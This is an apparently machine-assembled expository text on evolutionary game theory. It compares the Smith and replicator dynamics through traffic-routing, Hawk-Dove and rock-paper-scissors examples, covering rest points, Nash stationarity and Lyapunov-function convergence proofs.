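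Now suppose all the traffic starts on route 2, perhaps because route 1 has only just opened. Route 1 costs 5 and route 2 costs 10 + 9/4 = 12.25, so changing would save 7.25. Under the Smith dynamic, drivers begin to change at a rate of 3 × 7.25 = 21.75. By numerical integration, two thirds of the traffic is on route 1 after about 0.23 time units. Under the replicator dynamic, the rate is 3 × 0 × 7.25 = 0, and drivers never change because they can't meet anyone who uses route 1.

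If one driver in a thousand tries route 1, imitation can begin, but the flow on route 1 grows at a rate of only about 0.022 under the replicator dynamic, compared with 21.7 under the Smith dynamic.

*A Day-to-Day Dynamical Approach to the Most Likely User Equilibrium Problem* (2024) makes the same comparison for a general network. It concludes that the Smith dynamic better suits travellers who always have full information. The protocol requires less information than that, since a driver compares only two routes at a time.

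At equilibrium, all traffic uses route 1, which costs 5 + 9/2 = 9.5, while the empty route 2 costs 10. This is the only equilibrium, because route 1 never costs more than 9.5 and route 2 never costs less than 10. Near this state, almost everyone a driver meets is on route 1, so the two dynamics behave almost alike. Under both, the remaining flow on route 2 shrinks at a proportional rate of about 0.5, the cost difference at equilibrium.

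### Drivers who misperceive costs

In the original model, no driver ever changes to a costlier route. Real drivers may misjudge travel times, so Smith and Watling adapted the equation to a standard model of such errors, the logit model. It implies that if everyone could choose again at current costs, the ratio of traffic on route r to traffic on route s would be

e^(−c_r/θ) / e^(−c_s/θ),

where θ measures the size of the errors. This ratio doesn't depend on the costs of other routes, which is why it makes sense to compare routes two at a time.

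Smith and Watling divide the actual ratio, x_r/x_s, by the ratio that the logit model predicts. A result above 1 means that route r has too much traffic relative to route s. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by θ gives

g_rs = c_r − c_s + θ ln(x_r/x_s).

Traffic moves from r to s at the rate x_r[g_rs]+. This is Smith's formula with an extra term that favours the less crowded route. As θ approaches zero, the extra term vanishes, leaving the original Smith dynamic.

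The logarithm makes the comparison symmetrical, so reversing the order of the routes changes only the sign of the signal. In one of the paper's examples, 90 vehicles use the first route and 10 the second, a ratio of 9, while the logit model predicts a ratio of 1/4. The actual ratio is therefore 36 times the predicted one. If the signal were this number minus 1, it would be 35 in one order and −35/36 in the other. With the logarithm, it is ln 36 and −ln 36.

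The table shows the model applied to the two-route network, starting from flows of 2 and 1. The rates and resting flows follow from the formula above.

| Size of errors (θ) | Initial growth of route 1 | Final flow on route 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original Smith dynamic) | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 2.32 |

With θ = 1, the share of traffic on route 2 settles at about 15%, although that route's cost is about 1.8 higher. Some drivers switch to the higher-cost route by mistake, and the shares stop changing when these moves balance the moves to the lower-cost route.

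The formula describes the population, not a driver's reasoning. Smith and Watling say they don't assume that drivers perceive g_rs, which depends on how many people use each route. The formula also requires some traffic on every route at the start, because the logarithm has no finite value when a flow is zero.

Different models of adjustment can lead to the same final flows. Smith and Watling compare their model with the logit dynamic, in which revising drivers choose a route by logit probabilities regardless of their current route. They also compare it with a version that uses the ratio minus 1 instead of the logarithm of the ratio. With θ = 1, the flow on route 1 settles at 2.56 in all three models, but it initially grows at 0.89 under the logit dynamic, 2.56 with the logarithm and 11.9 with the ratio minus 1. Smith and Watling suggest choosing between the models by looking at how observed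 traffic approaches equilibrium.

Logit choice can also produce the replicator dynamic, without any imitation. In the cumulative logit model that *A Day-to-Day Dynamical Approach to the Most Likely User Equilibrium Problem* studies, travellers add up the costs of each route over time. If s_k is the running total for route k, they choose that route with a probability p_k proportional to e^(−r s_k), where r measures how strongly they favour routes with low totals. The ratio between two routes' probabilities is then

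p_k/p_j = e^(−r(s_k − s_j)).

In continuous time, each total grows at a rate equal to the current cost, so the logarithm of the ratio changes at rate −r(c_k − c_j). Under the replicator dynamic, the logarithm of x_k/x_j changes at rate F_k − F_j, which equals −(c_k − c_j) when payoffs are minus costs. The two models therefore follow the same paths, at speeds that differ by the factor r.

These travellers never copy anyone, but they need to know the cost of every route, including those they didn't take. An imitator needs only what she learns from one other person. In the cumulative model, every route also has a positive probability as long as its running total is finite, so no good route goes unused, even at the start.

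### How long a better strategy takes to spread

When one strategy always pays 1 more than the other, both equations have exact solutions. Let x be the share of the better strategy. Under the Smith dynamic,

ẋ = 1 − x.

The share that has not yet switched, 1 − x, shrinks at a constant proportional rate of 1. The time it takes the better strategy to rise from a share a to a share b is

T = ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

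Going from 1% to 50% takes ln(0.99/0.50) = ln 1.98 ≈ 0.68 time units. Going from 50% to 99% takes ln(0.50/0.01) = ln 50 ≈ 3.9.

Under the replicator dynamic,

ẋ = x(1 − x).

This is the logistic equation, under which the odds x/(1 − x) grow at a constant proportional rate of 1. The time x takes to rise from a to b is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds grow. The odds are 1 to 99 at 1%, 1 to 1 at 50%, and 99 to 1 at 99%. Rising from 1% to 50% therefore multiplies the odds by 99 and takes ln 99 ≈ 4.6 time units, as does rising from 50% to 99%.

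The Smith dynamic is fastest at the start, when nearly everyone can gain by switching. The replicator dynamic starts slowly because there are few people to copy, is fastest when 50% use the better strategy, and slows down again as fewer people are left to switch. From 50% onward, the two dynamics take a similar time, because by then an imitator will probably meet someone who uses the better strategy.

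A smaller initial share makes little difference to direct searchers but a large one to imitators:

| Initial share | Time to 50%, Smith | Time to 50%, replicator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 0.68 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 0.69 | Never |

Each time the initial share falls by a factor of 100, imitation takes about 4.6 time units longer. Direct search never takes longer than ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the payoff gap is d instead of 1, these times are divided by d.

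### The sampling factor

The times above leave out the sampling factor, the chance that a direct searcher draws the better strategy. This chance is 1/(n − 1) if she never draws the strategy she already uses. Sandholm's *Minicourse on Evolutionary Game Theory* (2018) and Mertikopoulos and Viossat let her draw from all n strategies, so the factor is 1/n. She then sometimes draws her own strategy and the revision changes nothing, just as when an imitator meets someone who uses the same strategy.

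The factor doesn't alter the population's path, but the replicator dynamic has no such factor, so including or omitting it can change which dynamic looks faster. Suppose that one strategy pays 1 more than all the others, which pay the same as each other. The equation for its share is the same as before except for the factor:

| Dynamic | From 1% to 50% | From 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, no sampling factor | 0.68 | 3.9 |
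| Smith, two strategies, factor 1/2 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Smith, ten strategies, factor 1/10 | 6.8 | 39 |
| Replicator, any number of strategies | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Without the factor, the Smith dynamic takes half as long as the replicator dynamic to go from 1% to 99%. With two strategies and a factor of 1/2, both take about 9.2 time units. With ten strategies, the Smith dynamic takes five times as long as the replicator dynamic, and it is slower even in the first half. Imitators draw the better strategy more often as it becomes common, whereas direct searchers still draw it only one time in ten.

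Saying that one dynamic is so many times faster than another therefore means little without specifying how often agents revise and how they draw candidates. Comparing stages within one dynamic is safer, because the factor cancels. In this example, the rise from 1% to 50% takes 15% of the time needed to go from 1% to 99% under the Smith dynamic, regardless of the number of strategies, and 50% under the replicator dynamic.

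Changing the time scale also cannot make an imitator find an unused strategy. With 1,000 strategies, direct searchers take about 693 time units to bring the better strategy from zero to 50%.

### Why rare strategies grow so fast under direct search

Dividing a strategy's growth by its share gives its proportional growth rate. For the Smith dynamic, this is

ẋ_i/x_i = (1/x_i) Σ_j x_j[F_i − F_j]+ − Σ_j [F_j − F_i]+.

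Suppose strategy i pays more than some strategy that many agents use. As x_i approaches zero, the inflow stays positive, so dividing it by x_i gives a proportional growth rate that rises without limit. In the example with two strategies and a payoff gap of 1, the rate is (1 − x)/x, where x is the better strategy's share. The rate is 99 when that share is 1% and 9,999 when it is 0.01%.

Under the replicator dynamic, the proportional growth rate is F_i − F̄, which can't exceed the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. In the same example, it is 0.99 at a share of 1% and 0.9999 at 0.01%. Other imitative protocols have a limit too. Their proportional growth rate is

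ẋ_i/x_i = Σ_k x_k(r_ki − r_ik),

where r_ki is the rate at which a k-user copies an i-user after meeting one. This is a weighted average of differences between imitation rates, so it can't exceed the highest imitation rate.

The proportional growth rate has no upper limit, but the rate at which agents switch does. When the better strategy has a share of 0.01%, its share grows at a rate of 0.9999 under the Smith dynamic, close to the maximum of 1 in this example. Dividing by that small share gives a proportional rate of 9,999. In a population of 1,000 agents, a strategy in use has at least one user, so its proportional rate can't exceed 999.

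The Smith dynamic and imitative dynamics also differ when a modeller traces a path backwards. Sandholm points out that the set of strategies in use never changes along a path of an imitative dynamic, however far back the path goes. A strategy with a 1% share today was rarer in the past but never absent. Under the Smith dynamic with a payoff gap of 1, the same strategy could have been absent as recently as 0.01 time units ago.

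Under the Smith dynamic, a rare strategy can grow proportionally faster than a common one with a higher payoff. Suppose that 80% of agents use strategy A (payoff 2), 1% use B (payoff 1), and 19% use C (payoff 0). A gains 0.38 from C and 0.01 from B, so its proportional growth rate is 0.39/0.80 ≈ 0.49. B gains 0.19 from C and loses 0.01 to A, so its rate is 0.18/0.01 = 18. B's rate is about 37 times A's, although its payoff is half of A's and below the population average of 1.61.

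Under the replicator dynamic, A's proportional growth rate is 2 − 1.61 = 0.39 and B's is 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. B's share shrinks, as it does whenever the average payoff is above 1. Under imitative protocols that meet Sandholm's condition on net imitation rates, strategies in use with higher payoffs always have higher proportional growth rates. This need not hold under the Smith dynamic, because agents draw candidate strategies from a list and so try a rare strategy as often as a common one.

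## Finding the states at which each dynamic stops

A dynamic's rest points are the states at which no strategy's share changes. Ideally these are the Nash equilibria of the game, because at any other rest point some agents could still do better by switching strategies. The Smith dynamic rests only at Nash equilibria in every game, while the replicator dynamic can also rest at other states.

### Nash stationarity and positive correlation

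Let V_i(x) be the growth rate ẋ_i of strategy i in state x. A dynamic satisfies Nash stationarity if

V(x) = 0 exactly when x is a Nash equilibrium.

It satisfies positive correlation if

V(x) ≠ 0 implies Σ_i V_i(x)F_i(x) > 0.

The sum measures a correlation because the growth rates add up to zero. If all n strategies are weighted equally, the covariance between growth rates and payoffs is the sum divided by n. In the earlier example, strategies A, B and C pay 1, 2 and 4 and have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their growth rates under the Smith dynamic are −2.0, −0.1 and 2.1, so the sum is −2.0 − 0.2 + 8.4 = 6.2. Under the replicator dynamic, the sum is 1.29.

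Positive correlation is a weak requirement. It can hold even when B shrinks under the Smith dynamic despite having an above-average payoff. It also doesn't mean that agents become better off over time, because payoffs change as agents switch strategies. In the Hawk-Dove game, the average payoff is about 1 when nearly all agents are Doves. As Hawks spread, it falls to 0.5 at the equilibrium, even though growth and payoffs are positively correlated throughout.

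Sandholm shows that positive correlation already gives half of Nash stationarity, namely that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. Let M be the highest payoff at an equilibrium. Because the growth rates add up to zero, subtracting M from every payoff leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ_i V_iF_i = Σ_i V_i(F_i − M).

Strategies in use earn M, so their terms are zero. An unused strategy can't shrink and earns at most M, so its term is zero or negative. The sum is therefore at most zero, which positive correlation allows only if V = 0.

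The other half, that the population rests nowhere else, depends on the protocol.

### Why direct comparison stops only at equilibrium

Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*, proves both properties for every pairwise comparison dynamic. The proof uses only the defining feature of this class, that the switch rate ρ_ij is positive exactly when j has a higher payoff than i.

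At any rest point of the Smith dynamic, nobody leaves the strategy that pays most, since no other strategy is better. Its share is constant, so nobody joins it either. Users of the second-best strategy would leave only for the best one, which nobody is joining, so nobody leaves the second-best strategy. Its share is constant too, so nobody joins it. Repeating this step for each strategy in order of payoff shows that nobody is switching at all. But any agent whose strategy paid less than the best would be switching at a positive rate, so all agents must be using a best strategy, and the state is a Nash equilibrium.

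Suppose again that A, B and C have payoffs 1, 2 and 4, and let a and b be the shares using A and B. Under the Smith dynamic, the share using C grows at the rate 3a + 2b, which is zero only if nobody uses A or B.

Here it is enough to look at the best strategy, as it is whenever agents can switch to any better strategy. The later steps matter when agents can switch to only some of the better strategies. Suppose A-users can switch only to B, and B-users only to C. Then C grows at the rate 2b, so b must be zero at a rest point. B grows at the rate a − 2b, so a must be zero as well. The argument works as long as every agent not using the best strategy can switch to at least one better strategy. Drivers who consider only routes close to their own may not find a better one among them, and traffic could then settle into a pattern that isn't an equilibrium.

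For positive correlation, consider what each switch contributes to the sum. An agent who moves from i to j adds F_j and removes F_i, so

Σ_i V_iF_i = Σ_i Σ_j x_i ρ_ij (F_j − F_i).

No term is negative, because agents switch only to better strategies. If the state is changing, some agents are switching, so at least one term is positive. Under the Smith protocol, each term is the share x_i times the square of the gain. With the shares from the example, the sum is 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 3² + 0.3 × 2² = 6.2, the same as before.

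Neither proof assumes that agents switch in proportion to the gain, so traffic stops changing at the equilibria, and only there, even if drivers respond to savings in some other way.

### Why imitation can stop elsewhere

Under an imitative protocol, a strategy's share changes at a rate equal to the share times its proportional growth rate, so an unused strategy stays unused. Because the proportional rate is bounded, the share of a strategy in use can approach zero but can't reach it in finite time.

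Imitation does satisfy positive correlation. The net flow from i to j is x_i x_j(r_ij − r_ji), where r_ij is the rate at which an i-user copies a j-user she has met. Adding up the contributions of all pairs of strategies gives

Σ_i V_iF_i = Σ_pairs x_i x_j (r_ij − r_ji)(F_j − F_i).

Let F_i be the payoff to strategy i, x_i the share of agents using it, and r_ij the rate at which an agent using i switches to j after meeting someone who uses j. Sandholm's condition on net imitation rates implies that r_ij − r_ji has the same sign as F_j − F_i, so the product x_i x_j (r_ij − r_ji)(F_j − F_i) is never negative. Under the replicator dynamic the two differences are equal, and summing this product over all pairs of strategies, counting each pair once, gives the variance of payoffs across the population.

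The sum is zero only if all strategies in use have the same payoff, so imitation stops at exactly these states. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no unused strategy has a higher payoff, but imitators can't respond to a strategy that nobody uses. Sandholm calls the rest points of imitative dynamics restricted equilibria, because each is a Nash equilibrium of the game without the unused strategies. They include every state in which all agents use the same strategy, however low its payoff. The traffic example, in which imitative drivers never find the newly opened road, is one such case.

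The same calculation covers a broader class of imitation rules, which Zino, Como and Fagnani (2017), in *On imitation dynamics in potential population games*, define by a single requirement. When two agents with different payoffs meet, the one who earns less must be more likely to copy the other. In one of their examples, an agent copies with probability

1/2 + arctan(K × gain)/π,

where the positive constant K can differ between pairs of strategies. With K = 1, she copies someone who earns 1 more with probability 0.75 and someone who earns 1 less with probability 0.25. Agents who follow this rule often make themselves worse off, but the population rests at the same states as under the replicator dynamic.

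In the interior of the state space, every strategy is in use, so agents who copy others cannot miss a strategy because nobody uses it. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026) notes that the replicator dynamic satisfies Nash stationarity there. The paper proves the same for higher-order versions, in which payoffs also pass through an auxiliary linear system, if that system is stable.

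### A game with six rest points under imitation and one under Smith

Suppose that animals in the Hawk-Dove game have a third strategy, Away. An animal that stays away forages elsewhere for a certain 0.75, and its opponent takes the whole resource of 2. The payoffs are

F_H = 2 − 3x_H, F_D = x_D + 2x_A and F_A = 0.75.

To find the restricted equilibria, the modeller takes each possible set of strategies in use, sets their payoffs equal and solves for the shares. Three strategies give seven sets, and ten would give 1,023. In this game, every set has a solution except Doves and Away without Hawks, because a Dove would then always earn at least 1.

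| Rest point under imitation | Payoff of strategies in use | Best unused strategy | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Hawk | −1 | Away (0.75) | 1.75 |
| All Dove | 1 | Hawk (2) | 1 |
| All Away | 0.75 | Hawk or Dove (2) | 1.25 |
| 1/2 Hawk, 1/2 Dove | 0.5 | Away (0.75) | 0.25 |
| 5/12 Hawk, 7/12 Away | 0.75 | Dove (1.17) | 0.42 |
| 5/12 Hawk, 5/12 Dove, 1/6 Away | 0.75 | None | – |

The modeller then checks whether any unused strategy pays more than the strategies in use. Only the state in the last row has no such strategy, so it is the game's only Nash equilibrium and the only rest point of the Smith dynamic. The half-and-half state was the equilibrium of the original game. With the added strategy, it is no longer an equilibrium, but it is still a rest point of the replicator dynamic.

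Other games have fewer extra rest points, or none. Rock-Paper-Scissors has one Nash equilibrium, and imitation adds three rest points, at which everyone makes the same move. Sandholm also uses a coordination game in which the three strategies pay x_1, 2x_2 and 3x_3. Each of the seven possible sets of strategies supports one Nash equilibrium there, so imitation adds no rest points.

### What happens when a few agents use the missing strategy

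No extra rest point is stable once a few agents use a missing strategy that pays more. Sandholm attributes this result to Bomze (1986) and Nachbar (1990). As Zino and colleagues point out, nobody uses the strategy with the highest payoff at such a state. The strategies in use have a proportional growth rate of zero there, so this strategy, which pays more, has a positive one. Payoffs vary continuously, so its growth rate stays above some positive number in a small region around the rest point. Once a few agents adopt the strategy, its share grows at least exponentially while the population remains in that region. The share can't grow this way forever, so the population must leave the region. For the same reason, no path that starts in the interior can converge to such a state.

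The outcome depends on which strategy the newcomers use. If a few newcomers to an all-Dove population stay away, they earn 0.75 while the Doves earn 1, so their share shrinks. If a few Hawks enter, they spread until half the population are Hawks. That state is also not a Nash equilibrium of the full game, but the population leaves it only if some animals stay away.

Instability therefore keeps imitators from converging to rest points that aren't equilibria of the full game only when the population starts in the interior, with every strategy in use. From any other start, imitators can copy only the strategies already in use. Zino and colleagues prove for potential games that the population approaches the equilibria of the game restricted to those strategies, which may not be equilibria of the full game.

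Even from an interior start, the population can take a long time to leave. Suppose that one animal in a million stays away and the rest are half Hawks and half Doves. If s is the share of Away, the replicator dynamic gives

ṡ = s(1 − s)(0.25 − 1.5s).

Under the replicator dynamic, Away takes about 37 time units to reach 1%, compared with about 0.04 under the Smith dynamic without a sampling factor. Away's share initially grows by only 0.00000025 per time unit under the replicator dynamic, so a program that stops when no share changes by more than one millionth per time unit would stop immediately and wrongly report a rest point. A modeller should therefore check the payoffs of rare and unused strategies as well as how fast the shares change.

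### Adding a little direct comparison to imitation

Agents don't have to give up imitation for the population to satisfy Nash stationarity. Suppose that they follow an imitative protocol with weight a and a pairwise comparison protocol with weight b, both positive. The mean dynamic is linear in the switch rates, so the combined dynamic is

C = aV + bW,

where V is the imitative dynamic and W the pairwise comparison dynamic. Sandholm proves that C satisfies both positive correlation and Nash stationarity, however small b is.

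At a Nash equilibrium, V and W are both zero because both satisfy positive correlation, so C is zero too. At any other state, W is not zero, because pairwise comparison dynamics rest only at equilibria. Positive correlation then gives Σ_i W_iF_i > 0, while Σ_i V_iF_i is positive or zero. The weighted sum

Σ_i C_iF_i = a Σ_i V_iF_i + b Σ_i W_iF_i

is therefore positive, which is impossible if C is zero. So C rests only at Nash equilibria, and its growth rates correlate positively with payoffs everywhere else.

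The proof requires only that V satisfy positive correlation and that W have the two properties. In *Excess Payoff Dynamics and Other Well-Behaved Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sandholm (2005) proved an earlier version for combinations of imitation with rules such as BNN, under which agents compare strategies with the population average. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) applies the theorem to mixtures of several direct rules.

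Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, consider it unrealistic to expect a whole population to follow one kind of rule. They allow mixtures of imitative and direct rules but exclude pure imitation. One of their examples is

ρ_ij = x_j[F_j − F_i]+ + 0.01[F_j − F_i]+,

which they describe as a close approximation of the replicator rule. If the population starts at half Hawks and half Doves, with nobody staying away, this rule gives

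ṡ = (s + 0.01)(1 − s)(0.25 − 1.5s).

Away now reaches 1% in about 2.9 time units, whereas it would never appear under pure imitation. The equation differs from the replicator version only in the factor s + 0.01, so a small weight on direct comparison has much the same effect as a small initial share. With a weight of one in a billion, the rise to 1% would take about 65 time units. The theorem holds for every positive weight, but a modeller needs to know the size of the weight to work out what happens within a given period.

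Biologists often add random mutation to the replicator dynamic for a similar purpose. Sandholm argues that this is a worse repair, because it moves the remaining rest points away from the exact equilibria. Suppose that one of two strategies always pays 1 more than the other and x is its share. If agents imitate 99% of the time and otherwise pick a strategy at random, then

ẋ = 0.99x(1 − x) + 0.01(1/2 − x).

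The population stops changing when about 0.5% of agents still use the worse strategy. If more than 99.5% use the better strategy, it loses users, which violates positive correlation. If agents sometimes compare payoffs directly instead, they never switch to the worse strategy, and the only rest point is the equilibrium x = 1, where everyone uses the better strategy.

Direct comparison can also come from a fixed minority who never imitate. The proof for pairwise comparison dynamics applies to this minority on its own, so at a rest point all its members use a best strategy. Imitators can then meet someone who uses a best strategy, and under pairwise proportional imitation, any imitator with a worse one would be switching. So at a rest point the whole population uses best strategies.

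### What a rest point at equilibrium justifies

Under Nash stationarity, an equilibrium is a state in which agents who follow a simple rule leave the population shares unchanged. The agents don't need to understand the game or predict one another. Sandholm notes that Nash suggested this kind of interpretation in his doctoral dissertation.

Among the other direct rules, BNN satisfies both properties and best response satisfies suitable versions of them, but both rules require more information. The logit dynamic satisfies both properties only approximately. In Sandholm's comparison, only pairwise comparison protocols are continuous, need little information and satisfy both properties exactly.

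Pairwise comparison requires agents to have access to unused strategies, but so does any dynamic that satisfies Nash stationarity. At every extra rest point of imitation, only unused strategies would improve an agent's payoff, so the population can leave only if someone is able to adopt one. If agents can't do this, the extra rest points may be the right predictions. For example, farmers who have never heard of a better crop won't plant it. In the 2005 paper, Sandholm similarly calls it plausible that a population remains with a single strategy in some economic settings, but in others he expects people to discover a successful strategy eventually.

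A modeller also can't use Nash stationarity to predict which equilibrium a population will reach, or whether it will reach one. In the earlier game, where A's payoff is 10x and B's is 3, the state with 30% A-users is a Nash equilibrium, but under the Smith dynamic the population stays there only if it starts at exactly 30%. If the share of A-users starts at 31%, it rises towards 100%, and if it starts at 29%, it falls towards zero.

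Adding direct comparison to imitation doesn't necessarily make an equilibrium stable. Sandholm shows this for direct rules that respond very weakly to small gains, such as in proportion to the square of a strategy's advantage over the average. Such a rule has almost no effect near an equilibrium, so apart from borderline cases, the imitative part alone determines whether the population returns after a small disturbance. Jeng and Martins need a further condition on payoffs to prove convergence for every rule that satisfies both properties. An ordinary population game meets that condition only if it is a potential game.

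## Showing that play converges, and recognising when it does not

A population that can rest only at Nash equilibria may still never reach one. To prove that it does, a modeller usually looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity computed from the population state that moves in one direction along every path and stops changing only at equilibrium. Whether such a function exists depends on both the game and the protocol.

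### Potential games

In a potential game, the payoffs are the partial derivatives of one function f, the potential. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

ḟ = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) ẋ_i = Σ_i F_i ẋ_i.

Positive correlation makes this sum positive whenever the shares are changing. The potential has a maximum, so it can't rise without limit, and the population approaches the rest points of the dynamic. The argument uses no other property of the protocol. *Finite composite games* (2015) lists six dynamics for which the potential is a Lyapunov function, including the Smith and replicator dynamics.

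The network with two routes, where c_1 = 5 + x_1²/2 and c_2 = 10 + x_2²/4, has the potential

f = −(5x_1 + x_1³/6 + 10x_2 + x_2³/12).

The potential rises from −21.4 at flows of 2 and 1 to −19.5 at the equilibrium, where all the traffic uses route 1. Over the same period, the total cost to all drivers rises from 24.25 to 28.5. A rising potential therefore shows that traffic is approaching equilibrium, but not that drivers are better off.

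The Smith and replicator dynamics can increase the same potential function yet reach different equilibria from the same starting point. In a coordination game whose three strategies have payoffs x_1, 2x_2 and 3x_3, starting shares of 57%, 28% and 15% give payoffs of 0.57, 0.56 and 0.45. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of the first payoff to the second grows at the proportional rate F_1 − F_2, so strategy 1 stays ahead and eventually everyone uses it.

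Under the Smith dynamic, users of strategy 3 switch to strategies 1 and 2 at nearly equal rates, 0.018 and 0.0165. Each newcomer to strategy 2 raises its payoff twice as much as a newcomer to strategy 1 raises the payoff of strategy 1. Strategy 2 therefore overtakes strategy 1 after about 0.65 time units and eventually takes over the population, so everyone earns 2. Under imitation, agents leaving strategy 3 are about twice as likely to meet a user of strategy 1 as a user of strategy 2. This cancels strategy 2's advantage, and everyone ends up earning 1.

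Imitation needs a further argument because it has rest points that are not equilibria. Zino and colleagues show that near such a rest point, every state in which somebody uses the strategy with the highest payoff has a higher potential than the rest point. A population that starts in the interior always contains somebody using that strategy. If it kept returning closer and closer to the rest point, its potential would have to fall back to the lower value there, but the potential never falls. The population must therefore approach Nash equilibria. If some strategies are missing at the start, the same proof applies to the game without them.

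### Stable games

A potential exists only if strategies affect one another symmetrically. Traffic often violates this, for example where vehicles on a side road must give way and those on the main road need not. A stable game requires only that

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009) describe this condition as self-defeating externalities in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*. If a few agents switch from strategy i to strategy j and this raises the payoff of j, it must raise the payoff of i by at least as much. Later papers often call these games contractive, because "stable" already describes how a dynamic behaves.

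To test a game with differentiable payoffs, a modeller changes the shares by small amounts z_i that add up to zero, works out the resulting payoff changes dF_i, and checks that Σ_i z_i dF_i is never positive. In the Hawk-Dove game with the extra strategy Away, the payoff changes are −3z_H, z_D + 2z_A and 0. Substituting z_A = −z_H − z_D gives

Σ_i z_i dF_i = −2z_H² − (z_H + z_D)².

This is negative for every nonzero change, so the game is strictly stable. Other stable games include zero-sum games, congestion games in which delay rises with traffic, and wars of attrition, in which each of two players waits for the other to give up.

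In a stable game, payoffs never favour moving away from an equilibrium x*. Hofbauer and Sandholm derive this by adding two inequalities. Stability gives (x − x*)·(F(x) − F(x*)) ≤ 0, and the definition of equilibrium gives (x − x*)·F(x*) ≤ 0. The sum is

(x* − x)·F(x) ≥ 0.

The payoff vector makes at most a right angle with the direction to equilibrium, and positive correlation requires the population to move at less than a right angle to the payoff vector. These two angles can add up to more than a right angle, so the population can still move away from the equilibrium.

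Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a rule for rock-paper-scissors under which play can fail to converge. Agents follow the BNN protocol, except that they almost ignore a move when the move it beats is doing well. The rule satisfies positive correlation and Nash stationarity, yet the population ends up cycling from many starting states. Guaranteeing convergence in stable games therefore requires a further condition on the protocol.

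### A quantity that falls under the Smith dynamic

For the Smith dynamic, a suitable function is

Ψ(x) = ½ Σ_i Σ_j x_i([F_j − F_i]+)².

The Lyapunov function for the Smith dynamic in contractive games is half the sum of squared gains still available to agents, which equals ½ Σ_i F_i ẋ_i. It is zero at Nash equilibria and positive everywhere else.

To see how Ψ changes, let

G_i = ½ Σ_k ([F_k − F_i]+)²

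be the contribution of one user of strategy i, so that Ψ = Σ_i x_i G_i. This sum changes for two reasons: payoffs change, which alters the G_i, and agents switch, which alters the x_i.

If payoffs change at rates Ḟ_i, G_i changes at the rate Σ_k [F_k − F_i]+(Ḟ_k − Ḟ_i). Multiplying by x_i and summing gives

Σ_i Σ_k x_i[F_k − F_i]+(Ḟ_k − Ḟ_i) = Σ_k ẋ_k Ḟ_k.

The equality holds because x_i[F_k − F_i]+ is the flow of agents from i to k, so Ḟ_k is added for every agent who joins k and subtracted for every agent who leaves. In a stable game, Σ_k ẋ_k Ḟ_k is never positive, because it is the expression in the test above with z_i replaced by the actual rates of change.

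The switching itself contributes

Σ_i Σ_j x_i[F_j − F_i]+(G_j − G_i).

Agents switch from strategy i to strategy j only if j has a higher payoff. After the switch, an agent would gain no more by moving to any other strategy k than it would have gained from i, and it can no longer gain by moving to j. So G_j is smaller than G_i, and every switch lowers Ψ.

In the earlier example, strategies A, B and C have payoffs of 1, 2 and 4 and shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their contributions G are 5, 2 and 0, so Ψ = 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.1. Switches from A to B lower Ψ at a rate of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, switches from A to C at 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, and switches from B to C at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

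In a stable game with continuously differentiable payoffs, Ψ therefore falls from any starting state until the population reaches the set of equilibria. Smith's 1984 proof of convergence assumed the same stability condition, expressed in terms of travel costs.

The replicator dynamic needs a different function, the relative entropy of the equilibrium x* with respect to the current state:

H(x) = Σ_i x*_i ln(x*_i/x_i).

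Because ẋ_i/x_i = F_i − F̄, its rate of change is

Ḣ = −Σ_i x*_i(F_i − F̄) = −(x* − x)·F(x) ≤ 0.

In a strictly stable game, Ḣ is negative away from equilibrium, so a population that starts in the interior converges. In other stable games, Ḣ can be zero away from equilibrium, and then the population need not get any closer to it. A modeller can compute Ψ from current shares and payoffs alone, but must know the equilibrium to compute H.

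### Impartiality

Hofbauer and Sandholm extend the Smith proof to rules of the form

ρ_ij = φ_j(F_j − F_i),

where φ_j is positive for positive gains and zero otherwise. They call these rules impartial, because the switch rate may depend on the new strategy and the size of the gain but not on the strategy the agent leaves. In Ψ, the integral of φ_j from zero to the gain replaces half the squared gain.

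If drivers respond only half as strongly to savings on a toll road as to savings on other roads, the rule is impartial as long as this applies to all drivers who consider the toll road. The rule isn't impartial if season-ticket holders for one route are slower to leave it than other drivers would be for the same saving.

The proof needs impartiality when it compares G_j with G_i. Impartiality means that two agents who consider the same strategy k respond according to the same function, so the one who stands to gain less also contributes less to Ψ. Without it, a user of the better strategy j might respond so strongly to k that G_j exceeds G_i, and a switch from i to j would raise Ψ. Hofbauer and Sandholm explain that good strategies could then lose users faster than bad ones.

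Without impartiality, pairwise comparison dynamics need not converge in every stable game. Potential games don't require impartiality, because positive correlation is enough for convergence. Unlike the result for pairwise comparison dynamics, the replicator result doesn't seem to hold when the underlying protocol changes. A modeller who is unsure of the exact switching function therefore has better reason to predict convergence under direct comparison than under imitation.

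### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors separates the two dynamics more clearly than any example so far. Let a win earn w, a loss cost l and a draw earn nothing. The payoffs are

F_R = w x_S − l x_P, F_P = w x_R − l x_S and F_S = w x_P − l x_R,

and the only equilibrium is one third of each move. Applying the test for stable games gives

Σ_i z_i dF_i = −½(w − l) Σ_i z_i².

Rock-paper-scissors is strictly stable if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts (the "good" game). If the two amounts are equal (the standard game), the sum is always zero. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds (the "bad" game), the sum is positive and the game isn't stable.

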